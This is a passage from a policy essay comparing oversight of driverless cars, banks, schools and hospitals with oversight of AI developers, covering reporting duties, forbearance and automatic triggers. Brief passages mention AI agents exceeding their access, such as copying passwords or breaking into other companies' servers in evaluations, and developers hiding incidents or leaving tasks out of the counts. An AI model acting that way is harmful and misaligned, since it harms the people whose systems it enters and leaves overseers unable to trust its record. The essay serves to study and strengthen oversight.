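The reporting duties would be the easiest to apply to other AI systems. A developer could report near misses and usage every three months and confirm when it had nothing to report. It could lose its permission to operate if it misled the overseer. Limits on where a car may drive correspond to limits on which tasks and tools an AI system may use. An overseer could bar an agent from banking, as the DMV barred Waymo from freeways, if the developer had built a way to turn off that access.

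A developer can recall any model it hosts through a software update, but it can't recall published weights this way. Waymo's experience suggests that an overseer should test the fix before widening access again.

Miles are much harder to replace as a unit of measurement for AI agents. A mile in one Waymo car roughly matches a mile in another, so a regulator can compare companies and years. An AI agent's task might be answering one email or spending a weekend inside a bank's computer systems. A developer that reported fewer incidents per task could have made its agent safer, or could only have given it more small tasks such as emails. An overseer could count each kind of task separately, but most of the counts would be small, and under the rule of three, even a small count with no incidents can't rule out a high rate of harm.

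The public also helps to monitor driverless cars. The case against Waymo drew on a school district's records, a television report and a video of the Highway Patrol incident that spread on social media, none of which required Waymo's cooperation. When an AI agent copies a password or gives a bad answer in a private conversation, there may be no witness, and the evidence may exist only in the developer's logs. Cruise's omissions came to light after a crash on a public street, but a similar omission by an AI company could stay hidden much longer.

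Finally, a regulator can compare driverless cars with human drivers, whose rate of injury is known and which society already tolerates. Some other AI systems allow a similar comparison. An overseer could compare the payment agent, for instance, with the clerks it replaces. But there is no ordinary human rate for the kind of break-in that Anthropic found four times in its own evaluations, so an overseer would have to decide how many were too many without that comparison.

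## Delay: bank supervisors who saw the problem and waited

Bank supervisors have the access, independence and authority that AI overseers mostly lack, yet they have repeatedly found and documented serious problems at a bank, then held back until it failed. This forbearance is the main threat to the fourth premise, that the overseer acts.

### Why supervisors wait

Waiting usually looks reasonable to a supervisor at the time. An order against a weak bank can cause the failure it is meant to prevent, because depositors who hear of it may withdraw their money. The evidence is rarely conclusive, and the bank employs capable people to dispute it. Its managers promise to improve, often sincerely. If the supervisor closes the bank, critics can always claim that it would have recovered.

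Suppose that closing a weak bank today would cost the deposit insurance fund $100 million. If the supervisor waits a year, the bank has a 20 per cent chance of recovering at no cost to the fund and an 80 per cent chance of failing with a loss of $300 million. Waiting then costs the fund $240 million on average. With these losses, waiting is cheaper only if the chance of recovery is above two-thirds, and the bank's managers will usually argue that it is. Waiting also gives the supervisor a 20 per cent chance of avoiding a public failure, which closing the bank would make certain.

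*Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. It found that in about half of these cases supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying causes. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest measures, and GAO judged that regulators should have been tougher in 37 of the 72 cases. Regulators chose which banks to treat firmly, so this was not an experiment. But they probably kept the strongest measures for the worst banks, which should have made those measures look less effective than they were.

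### A rule that binds the supervisor

Congress took away some of that discretion in 1991. Many savings-and-loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, had failed in the previous decade, and critics blamed regulators for acting too late. The new law introduced prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take stronger measures as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what a bank would have left after paying everything it owed, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to.

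The law sorts banks into five categories. The thresholds below, from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), applied during the 2008 financial crisis. Risk-weighted assets count risky loans in full and safer assets for less.

| Category | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No extra measures |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | Permission to take deposits through brokers |
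| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | At least one stronger measure, such as selling shares, merging or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Closure, normally within 90 days |

Regulators also apply two other capital ratios, and a bank that falls short on any of them drops to a lower category.

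Binding the supervisor has several advantages. Regulators told GAO that the rule helps state officials close a bank when they are under heavy pressure to hold off. It also gives them a procedure to follow, which is useful because few of them had closed a bank since the early 1990s. The 90-day period gives possible buyers time to inspect the bank, which leads to higher bids. Banks also hold extra capital to stay well away from the thresholds. In the earlier calculation about distant sanctions, the rule raises *q*, the chance that the overseer takes the next step.

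### Capital falls too late

The rule's weakness is that it responds to reported capital, which can lag behind a bank's losses. A bank with $100 million in loans and $92 million in deposits has $8 million in capital. If borrowers stop paying back $12 million of the loans, the bank's reported capital stays at $8 million until it records the losses, perhaps a year later. By then the bank owes more than it owns, and a plan to restore capital comes too late.

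One study from the 1990s that GAO cites found that a bank's capital would probably fall low enough to trigger intervention only after examiners knew of the bank's problems. Another applied the new capital thresholds to 1984 through 1989 and found that most banks at significant risk of failing would not have counted as undercapitalised.

The 2008 crisis was the first severe test. From 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest capital categories. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had been dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30, or about 5 per cent, had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without being identified as undercapitalised.

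All 270 failures after corrective action cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for the 25 other failures. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that corrective action had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The rule achieved little once a bank had crossed the threshold, but it may have done more good overall, since this comparison leaves out any banks that survived because the rule had led them to hold more capital.

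Supervisors often had earlier warnings. GAO examined 252 of the failed banks and found that regulators had put more than 80 per cent of them on a watch list within the two years before failure. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or became undercapitalised. For these banks, the third premise held because the overseer saw the warning in time, but the fourth premise failed.

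An earlier trigger would have caused more false alarms. GAO built a model that used bad loans, earnings and how easily a bank could raise cash, as well as capital. In early 2008, the model put the average chance of failing within a year at 20 per cent for banks that would later fail without crossing the capital thresholds, and at about 3 per cent for healthy banks. If the estimate was accurate, four out of five banks with a 20 per cent score would survive the year. Such a score could justify an extra inspection or a limit on growth, but hardly closing the bank.

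### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology companies and held their cash. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were too large for insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of the deposit money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

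In April 2023 the Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a review of what had gone wrong. Its supervisors had recorded 31 problems that the bank had not yet fixed, about three times as many as at similar banks. One dated from 2019, two from 2020, 12 from 2021, 15 from 2022 and one from January 2023. Twelve of them required the bank's immediate attention. The Federal Reserve's records show how slowly its response developed:

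| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations for 2020 and 2021 | Weak management of interest-rate risk | Gave advice but issued no formal finding |
| May to July 2021 | Risk management that needed improvement | Rated the bank satisfactory overall, with strong liquidity |
| November 2021 | Basic faults in its plans for a cash shortage | Issued six findings but postponed a downgrade |
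| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | Issued three findings requiring immediate attention |
| August 2022 | Much the same weaknesses | Downgraded the bank for the first time and planned an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Customers had moved out $49 billion that year | Sent a warning memo to senior officials |

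On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. By comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March, when supervisors had been working on the enforcement agreement for more than seven months and still had only a draft.

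The supervisors had considered a downgrade in autumn 2021 but decided they lacked enough support for it, because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. Staff told reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Also in 2021, the supervisors told the bank to expect an agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. In practice, major decisions also needed consensus between the regional supervisors and staff in Washington. The Federal Reserve concluded that its approach had been "too deliberative".

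Michael Barr, who oversaw the review, had recently taken charge of the Fed's bank supervision, so he had an interest in blaming his predecessor's policies. The review concedes that the effect of those policies is hard to judge, but the dates in the table don't depend on that judgment.

Prompt corrective action never began. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the bank's parent company had a core capital ratio of 12 per cent at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size. The rules let it leave unrealised losses on its bonds out of that figure. Under the stricter rules in force before 2019, losses on its available-for-sale bonds would have reduced its capital by $1.9 billion.

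The planned agreement might not have saved the bank even if it had taken effect in autumn 2022. It was informal, so regulators could not have enforced it with sanctions, and rising interest rates had already reduced the value of the bonds. An order in November 2021 to hold more cash and limit interest-rate risk would have had a much better chance, because most of the rise in rates was still to come. Delay therefore weakens the fifth premise as well as the fourth.

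### How many open findings are too many?

GAO reviewed the Federal Reserve's rules for moving from a finding to an enforcement action. The rules listed ten factors for examiners to consider, including the number of open findings, but set no threshold for that number. GAO recommended clearer procedures with measurable criteria, and the Federal Reserve agreed. GAO also asked Congress to consider requiring triggers based on problems other than low capital, such as interest-rate risk or poor management.

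The bank had 17 open findings at the end of 2019. If the Fed had been required to decide on stronger action at 15, it would have had to do so more than three years before the bank failed. But that threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and many sound banks might also have reached it. An examiner who does not want to start an enforcement action can also avoid the trigger by combining three findings into one.

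A limit on how long a problem may stay open is harder to avoid. Signature Bank in New York failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. In 2018, its federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), had recommended that it plan better for a cash shortage, and those recommendations were still open in 2023. The FDIC issued its first enforcement action against the bank the day before it failed. In August 2023, the FDIC told examiners to consider stronger action when a serious concern remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to take it. Under that rule, examiners would have had to consider stronger action at Signature as early as 2019, and to give their reasons if they decided to wait.

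Federal Reserve officials objected that precise criteria would leave examiners less room to respond to new kinds of risk. FDIC officials pointed out that the warning signs of one crisis might not precede the next. These are good reasons to keep discretion alongside a rule, but the regulators have also been reluctant to adopt rules that would bind them. After GAO recommended additional triggers in 2011, the regulators formed a working group and decided not to ask Congress for any. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also required the Federal Reserve to write rules for earlier intervention at large banks, which the Fed proposed in 2012 but never finished.

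### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's supervisor, FINMA, took many steps against the bank but held back the last one. In its own account of the collapse, published in December 2023, FINMA (2023) blamed repeated scandals, management errors and a strategy the bank had not carried out properly, which together destroyed the confidence of clients, investors and markets. Swissinfo reports that FINMA had imposed increasingly drastic measures and believed it had reached the limits of its legal powers. The head of its banks division said it had acted "early and resolutely", according to The Swiss Times' *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management* (2023). The bank's managers had resisted FINMA's instructions and asked for lighter rules.

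In March 2023 the Swiss finance minister, the central bank and the financial regulator FINMA arranged for UBS to take over its rival Credit Suisse. FINMA did not withdraw Credit Suisse's licence or put it through formal resolution, the procedure for restructuring or winding up a failing bank. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, which advised the Swiss government, notes that Credit Suisse was the first bank of global importance to come so close to resolution. Nobody had tried the procedure on a bank of that size, and a mistake could have spread panic abroad.

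Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that Credit Suisse had earned full marks for its resolution planning only months before the rescue. Even so, the authorities were unwilling to use the plan.

FINMA also lacked a useful middle step, because it could not fine banks. It asked for that power after the collapse. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory would have predicted trouble from such a gap.

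FINMA was judging its own work, but it fairly points out that supervisors cannot prevent every bank failure. Wenger (2025), in *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle*, summarises a parliamentary inquiry that also blamed mismanagement but concluded that the authorities should have been more alert to the danger. Withdrawing Credit Suisse's licence earlier might have started the same run, so the authorities would have needed smaller penalties to impose while the bank was still sound enough to survive them.

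### Did supervisors chase paperwork?

Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) instead argued that Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had behaved like management consultants and paid too little attention to the core risks that sank the bank. The 31 open findings give this some support. Thirteen concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk.

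In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its approach, telling supervisors to focus on material financial risks rather than "processes, procedures and documentation" that pose no threat to a bank's soundness, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed releases new principles for bank supervision* (2025). Simpson Thacher's *Fed Issues New Principles to Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities* (2025) explains that examiners can again make non-binding observations, and must no longer give disproportionate weight to management when rating a bank. The Fed updated the principles in April 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the new version favours the banks on balance (*Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles*, 2026).

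The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, went further and wrote a binding rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. Under the rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice counts as unsafe only if it departs from prudent standards and has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. A 1966 definition, which some courts have used, covered imprudent practices whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Replacing "possible" with "likely" makes it harder for supervisors to act early.

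The new rule also sets a standard for formal findings. Under the 2025 proposal, examiners could issue a finding only for a violation of banking law or an imprudent practice. The practice must have materially harmed the bank, or be one that could reasonably be expected to materially harm the bank or cause the insurance fund a material loss. Examiners could still point out lesser faults, but could not treat these like findings. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

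Supporters told the agencies that too many findings were unrelated to financial risk and that bank staff were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. They also argued that a published standard would make findings easier for banks to contest. A shorter list of findings might also help supervisors, if it leads a bank's board to take each one seriously. The OCC and FDIC cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks.

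Opponents replied that weak procedures often appear before financial losses, and that banks might now improve their profits at the expense of their controls. The agencies answered that these commenters had not demonstrated the link between weak procedures and later losses, and that the agencies' own experience contradicted it. Silicon Valley Bank is at least one example of the link. The six findings that examiners issued in November 2021 concerned its stress tests, contingency plan and other ways of managing liquidity, and the bank later failed because it could not meet withdrawals. At the time of the findings, its liquidity still had the highest possible rating. Under the new standard, examiners might have had to show why material harm was reasonably foreseeable at a bank that appeared to have plenty of cash.

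Both sides are partly right. Supervisors should have paid more attention to the bonds, and a sharper focus on financial risk might have led them to do so sooner. But their main failure was taking so long to act on what they had found, and a higher standard of proof is more likely to lengthen that delay than shorten it.

### What an automatic trigger can fix

An automatic trigger can stop a bank from delaying action for another quarter by making another promise, but it works best when it uses a measure that moves early and the first response is mild. When a bank deteriorates quickly, however, prompt corrective action responds to a measure that moves late and soon leads to closure.

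A trigger can't work if nobody measures the danger, as at Davis-Besse, but it can force a response once somebody has found it. Mehta argues that AI companies and governments have put more work into discovering risks than into making sure they are acted on. A trigger based on overdue repairs would help without requiring anyone to calculate how dangerous a model is. If a developer missed a deadline in its corrective plan, the freeze on expansion described earlier could start automatically and last until the overseer had tested the repair.

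The Federal Reserve imposed a freeze of this kind in 2018, when it limited Wells Fargo's growth. A similar limit on Silicon Valley Bank at the end of 2019, when it had 17 open findings, would have kept it at about a third of its eventual size. But the limit would have angered a fast-growing bank that supervisors still rated satisfactory, so they would have found it hard to impose without a rule.

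An automatic freeze is also much faster than a negotiated agreement. The Fed spent over seven months drafting an agreement for Silicon Valley Bank, longer than Anthropic took to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. But a freeze only holds a system at its current size and doesn't make it safer. If an agent can break into another company's servers in an afternoon, the overseer needs limits already in place and a tested shutdown.

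## Repeated misses: whether corrective steps improve schools and hospitals

Schools and hospitals offer the best evidence on the fifth premise, that the overseer's action changes the outcome. Thousands of American schools and dozens of English hospital organisations have missed official targets and gone through a set sequence of interventions. Researchers have measured what happened afterwards.

### No Child Left Behind, year by year

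The US No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, made states test pupils in reading and maths every year from third to eighth grade (roughly ages 8 to 14) and once in high school. Each state wrote its own tests, chose the score that counted as "proficient" and set a yearly target for the share of pupils who had to reach it. A school had to meet the target for its pupils as a whole and for every sizeable group among them, such as poor pupils, disabled pupils, pupils learning English and each main ethnic group.

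A first miss carried no penalty. After that, schools that received federal money for teaching poor children moved through a fixed sequence:

| Misses in a row | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| 2 | The school wrote an improvement plan, and its pupils could transfer to a better-performing school in the district |
| 3 | Poor pupils could also get free tutoring, often from private companies |
| 4 | Corrective action: the district took at least one step such as a new curriculum, new staff, an outside adviser or a longer school day |
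| 5 | The district planned a restructuring |
| 6 | The district carried it out by replacing most of the staff, reopening the school as a charter school, bringing in an outside manager, handing it to the state or making another major change |

A single good year held a school at its current step, and two in a row released it.

The first two steps depended on parents to use them, and few did. GAO counted about 31,000 pupils who transferred in 2003–04, around 1 per cent of those eligible. Neither step required the school to change its teaching beyond what it wrote in its own plan.

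### Schools just above and just below the line

Schools that went through these steps were doing worse to begin with, so comparing them with all the schools that didn't would be misleading. Economists instead compare schools just below the target with schools just above it. Suppose a school of 200 pupils needs 70 per cent of them to pass. A school with 139 passes misses the target and a school with 141 meets it, and two pupils having a bad morning could explain the difference. The schools are otherwise much alike, but only one faces a sanction. If schools that just missed the target later do better on average than schools that just met it, the sanction is probably the reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, provides little evidence about schools far below the target, which are often the ones that most need to improve.

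Thomas Ahn and Jacob Vigdor applied it to North Carolina's public schools in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind's Accountability Sanctions on School Performance* (2014). They found signs of improvement in schools that had just entered the sequence, which suggests that the threat of sanctions had some effect. The intermediate steps had no significant effect. Restructuring, which changed how a school was led and managed, had the strongest effect and helped pupils at all levels. The smaller gains at other steps went mainly to low-performing pupils, but Ahn and Vigdor found no evidence that schools had diverted resources from high performers.

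Chakrabarti, in *Incentives and Responses under No Child Left Behind*, used the same method in Wisconsin and found that schools there also improved after a first miss. They improved in reading, which counted towards the target, and in language arts, which did not, so they were probably doing more than drilling pupils for one test.

The result for restructuring comes from one state. Few schools reached that step, so the estimate is also based on fewer cases than the estimates for the early steps.

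If the North Carolina result is right, it only partly fits the theory of escalation. Ayres and Braithwaite expected a severe final step to make the milder ones work, so schools should have tried harder as restructuring came closer. Perhaps they did, but didn't know what to change. In later work, Ahn and Vigdor (2023) argue that pressure may not work unless someone prescribes what to do, because it can also cause harm that cancels out the benefit, for instance by driving teachers away. They note that No Child Left Behind was unusual in prescribing specific measures. But the transfers and tutoring it prescribed did not change the school's own teaching.

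### Did pupils learn more nationally?

Scores on a state's own test can rise because teachers prepare pupils for that test. Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The impact of No Child Left Behind on student achievement*, therefore used a national test, which is given to a sample of pupils and has no consequences for their schools. The law changed less in states that were already holding schools to account before 2002, so they compared the change in those states' scores with the change in states where such accountability was new.

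By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' average maths score by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Eighth-graders improved in maths too, especially those from groups that had been doing badly. Dee and Jacob found no gain in fourth-grade reading.

This is a substantial effect for a national policy, but it combines the effects of testing, publicity, threats and sanctions. Schools also changed in other ways. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) found that districts spent more in response to the law, without matching federal money, and that teachers shifted time towards reading and maths. The national results therefore support holding schools to account, but they can't show that any particular step in the sequence worked.

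### A target that nearly everyone would miss

The law required every pupil to be proficient by the 2013–14 school year. Many states had set low targets for the first years and steep increases for later ones, so more schools failed as the deadline approached. The Center on Education Policy, a research group, estimated that 48 per cent of public schools missed their targets in 2011. The share was about 11 per cent in Wisconsin and 89 per cent in Florida, but much of this gap came from differences in the states' tests, pass marks and yearly targets rather than in how well their pupils were doing.

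The separate targets for each group made failure even more likely. If a school had ten targets and an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten in about 60 per cent of years (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

When half the schools miss their targets, a miss no longer helps the overseer decide where to look first, and no state could restructure half its schools. The law was also hard to correct. It formally expired in 2007, as AEI's *Were All Those Standardized Tests for Nothing?* notes, but stayed in force because Congress could not agree on a replacement. From 2011 the Obama administration offered waivers to states that adopted their own approved plans for standards, teacher evaluation and weak schools, and more than 40 states received one.

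Congress replaced the law in December 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which dropped the universal target and the fixed sequence. States must still identify their weakest schools but have much more freedom in deciding what to do about them.

The waivers were forbearance on a national scale. An overseer soon has to suspend a trigger that nearly everyone will set off. The White House's first condition for restoring Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a guarantee against every jailbreak. It had the same fault and lasted less than three weeks.

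### How schools and states raised the numbers

No Child Left Behind judged schools by their pass rates, which gave them a reason to favour pupils just below the pass mark, as described earlier under Goodhart's law. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found that Chicago pupils in the middle of the achievement range made clear gains in reading and maths after the law took effect, but the weakest pupils did not. The same thing had happened after a similar reform by the city in 1996.

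Chakrabarti also found that schools in Wisconsin concentrated on pupils near the pass mark, but not at the expense of the strongest and weakest pupils. Extra attention for pupils near the pass mark is therefore well documented, but harm to other pupils seems to depend on the place.

States could make their schools look better by making the test easier to pass. Federal statisticians placed the states' pass marks on the scale of the national test and found that 15 states had lowered at least one standard in reading or maths between 2005 and 2007. The law allowed this because it let states define proficiency, much as AI companies now define "adequate" safeguards in their own policies.

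Schools could also keep weak pupils away from the test. The economist David Figlio studied Florida's earlier state testing in *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), using 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two pupils. Low-scoring pupils generally received longer suspensions than high-scoring ones. The gap widened around the time of the test, but only in the grades that took it.

No Child Left Behind required schools to test at least 95 per cent of pupils, which made this kind of exclusion harder. But officials could still change who counted as a pupil in the tested grade. In El Paso, Texas, a superintendent went to prison after pleading guilty in 2012 to fraud that included a scheme to keep weak pupils out of the tenth-grade test. Officials held some back a year and moved others past the grade. An AI overseer that counts incidents per task would likewise need to check which tasks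 the developer leaves out of the count.

### Billions of dollars in help

The federal government later combined compulsory changes with a great deal of money. In 2010 it awarded about $3.5 billion in School Improvement Grants for some of the lowest-performing schools in every state. A school that took the money had to follow one of four models:

- **Transformation:** replace the principal, evaluate teachers partly by their pupils' progress, and reform teaching.
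- **Turnaround:** replace the principal and at least half the staff, and reform teaching.
- **Restart:** reopen as a charter school or under an outside operator.
- **Closure:** send the pupils to better schools in the district.

In *School Improvement Grants* (2017), Dragoset, Thomas and colleagues evaluated the programme for the US Department of Education. Using the same method as Ahn and Vigdor, they compared 190 schools that qualified for a grant with 270 that missed the cutoff. By the third year, the estimated effect was 0.01 standard deviations in maths and 0.08 in reading, and the high school graduation rate was 5 percentage points lower. None of these differences was statistically significant.

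One possible reason is that the grants changed schools' practices less than they appeared to. Dragoset and colleagues asked schools which of 35 recommended practices they used. Schools following one of the models reported an average of 22.8, compared with 20.3 at other schools in the study. In the stricter comparison at the cutoff, the researchers could not tell whether the grants had led schools to adopt any additional practices.

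FutureEd, a think tank, objected that the sample was too small to detect real effects and included too many urban schools. The sample did overrepresent urban schools, which made up 88 per cent of the study's grant schools but 58 per cent of grant schools nationally. THE Journal's *School Improvement Grant Program Results Based on 'Underpowered' Research* (2018) reports that FutureEd also reviewed 17 state and local studies, covering 449 schools, and that 12 of the studies found improvements. AIR, a research organisation that worked on the federal evaluation, accepts in *Did School Improvement Grants Work Anywhere?* that there was no national effect but points to states, districts and schools where the grants did work.

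The objection is somewhat persuasive for reading, where a true gain of 0.08 would be worth having, but less so for maths, where the best estimate is almost zero. Even if the grants did nothing on average, successful places would be easy to find afterwards in a programme that reached more than a thousand schools.

The evaluation gives some evidence on whether replacing staff works. In grades 6 to 12, maths scores rose by 0.28 standard deviations in turnaround schools and 0.08 in transformation schools, which did not have to replace half their staff. But the turnaround schools started with poorer and lower-scoring pupils, which might explain the difference, and in the elementary grades the two models did equally well. Both models required a new principal, so the evaluation's finding of no overall effect is a reason to be cautious about Ahn and Vigdor's result for restructuring.

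### Hospitals in special measures

England borrowed its system for failing hospitals from its school inspectors. In February 2013 a public inquiry reported on appalling care at the Mid Staffordshire trust (a public organisation that runs hospitals or other health services). A review then examined 14 trusts with high death rates. The review found significant problems in all 14, according to *Special measures*, a report by the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services. Eleven of them entered the new "special measures" regime that July.

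In later years, a trust typically entered special measures if the CQC rated its leadership and at least one other aspect of its care, such as safety, "inadequate". The CQC could only recommend entry, and a separate body, NHS Improvement, decided. From late 2015, NHS Improvement kept an unpublished watch list of trusts that seemed to be heading for special measures. Of the 47 trusts put on this list, 18 later entered special measures.

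*The Special Measures for Quality and Challenged Provider Regimes* (Vindrola-Padros, Ledger and colleagues, 2022) describes the support and scrutiny that trusts received under these regimes. A trust could get an improvement director, usually an experienced health service manager, and a better-performing trust as a "buddy". It could also apply for up to £500,000. It faced new inspections, frequent progress reports and a lot of bad publicity. Many trusts also changed their senior managers or board.

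The national evaluation, by Fulop, Capelas Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid evaluation of the Special Measures for Quality and challenged provider regimes*, covered all 62 trusts that had been in special measures or on the watch list by 2019. For most measures, the researchers tracked how far each trust was from the national average before, during and after its time in the regime:

| Measure | What happened, relative to other trusts |
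|---|---|
| Emergency patients waiting over four hours | Fell on entry and kept falling |
| Deaths compared with the number expected | Fell on entry and kept falling |
| Patients stuck in hospital after they could leave | Fell on entry |
| Waits for cancer treatment and planned care | No change |
| Emergency caesareans | Rose on entry, after falling beforehand |
| Staff sickness | No change at first, better after the trust left |
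| Staff survey | Better in five of nine areas between entry and exit |

The changes on entry to special measures were modest, about 0.19 standard deviations for emergency waits and 0.10 for deaths. Trusts often enter when their performance is unusually poor, and some would have improved anyway. Fulop and colleagues accounted for each trust's earlier trend, but they had no comparison group of trusts that had narrowly avoided special measures. Their evidence that the intervention caused the improvement is therefore weaker than that from North Carolina's schools.

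Hospitals can also game the four-hour measure. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours. Faking a fall in deaths is much harder, although the expected number of deaths depends on how thoroughly a hospital records its patients' illnesses. Fulop and colleagues found that the trend in deaths improved even when they left out the first 11 trusts, which officials had selected partly for their high death rates.

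### Shame, recruitment and return

Officials described special measures as support, but many staff felt it was a punishment. Vindrola-Padros and colleagues interviewed people at eight trusts, who recalled being "devastated", "ashamed" and "mortified". Managers spent much of their time gathering data for overlapping groups of regulators. One of the evaluators, writing in the Nuffield Trust's *How do organisations enter special measures for quality?*, heard that recruitment became harder, especially where staff could choose another employer nearby. This is a serious drawback because staff shortages were one reason trusts got into trouble.

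Some staff were relieved that somebody would finally deal with old problems such as bullying, and many came to see the regime as a necessary push. Four of the 12 trusts the evaluators approached declined to take part, so the most bitter experiences may be missing from the interviews.

Recovery took longer than officials had planned. *Special measures five years on*, by NHS Providers, the association that represents trusts, reports that officials expected trusts to leave special measures within 12 months, but that the average stay at the time was 17 months. By the time of the national evaluation, trusts that had left had stayed an average of 27 months, with a range from 5 to 49. Of the 36 trusts that had entered, 16 left within two years.

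The evaluation's summary gives a much lower figure, 15.8 per cent. That matches three of the 19 trusts in its cost analysis, which covered only 2017 to 2019 and did not count a trust as a success if it was back in trouble within a year.

Four trusts entered special measures a second time, and three others went onto the watch list after leaving. The evaluators could not fully explain why. Among the trusts they visited, those that had not yet recovered tended to have rapid turnover of senior managers, poor relations with staff, old buildings or financial trouble across the region. A new chief executive can do little about old buildings or regional finances. Fulop and colleagues concluded that lasting improvement needs two or three years and a stable leadership team.

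A Recovery Support Programme replaced special measures for trusts, and a Provider Improvement Programme is now replacing that. Under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27*, an automated process scores every trust against a set list of metrics and places it in one of four segments, from high performers to trusts with widespread problems. NHS England's *Methodology, latest segmentation and scoring results* adds a fifth segment for the most challenged trusts. The scores appear in public league tables.

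The new system covers every trust and can detect a decline without an inspection. It also gives trusts more reason to concentrate on whatever the formula counts. Officials have kept some discretion over the most intensive interventions. In April 2026, a minister said in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Hospitals* (2026) that trusts qualify for a new intensive recovery programme through a combination of long-standing problems, 11 or more years of deficits and a place in segment five.

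### When corrective steps work

For corrective steps to work, the institution has to be able to comply with them. The evidence for this comes mainly from the hospital evaluation, where some causes of failure lay outside the trust's control. AI developers can face the same problem because some faults, such as jailbreaks, have no known complete repair. An overseer that sets a deadline for fixing one completely will get a missed deadline or a misleading report, so it would do better to narrow the system's use.

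The evidence for combining help with sanctions is mixed. Special measures provided both, and several results improved, but that finding comes from one evaluation without a close comparison group. School Improvement Grants also provided both, with far more money, and had no measurable effect on average. The interviews in the eight trusts suggest that the help has to fit the trust's needs. One trust's first buddy was a big-city teaching hospital that worked on problems the trust didn't urgently need to solve. Similarly, a small AI company with a poor monitoring system might benefit more from an engineer who had built a good one than from another audit.

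Targets also need to be attainable. The evidence for this is the history of No Child Left Behind rather than an experiment, but it covers a whole country and is hard to attribute to other causes. An attainable target can still be demanding. For example, an overseer could require the payment agent to halve its error rate within six months, then tighten the limit again once the agent had met it.

The evidence for the value of a credible last step comes mainly from one study, of schools in North Carolina. Only Ahn and Vigdor measured the steps of a long sequence separately, and the one that clearly worked changed who ran the school. The ladder for AI described earlier has no such step, because all eight of its interventions act on the model or its customers. Bank regulators can require a failing bank to replace its managers, and an AI overseer could have a similar power over the executive responsible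 for safety. One study is too little evidence to justify using that power routinely, but the power would give the overseer another option when a company has failed to meet several corrective plans and the same people keep writing them.

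## Provisional approval: medicines sold before the promised evidence arrives

Under provisional approval, a regulator allows wide use of a product on partial evidence, on the condition that the maker finishes a study later. The product can become hard to remove if people come to depend on it before anyone knows whether it works, just as schools and hospitals usually stay open when they miss their targets because people depend on them. The best-documented example of provisional approval is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) accelerated approval of medicines.

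Medicines normally go through three phases of trials before anyone can sell them. The first tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, the second looks for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred, and the third compares the medicine with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. Each phase limits how many people a bad drug can harm. Accelerated approval allows a medicine to be sold to every patient with the condition, often after the second phase.

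### How the burden of proof shifts

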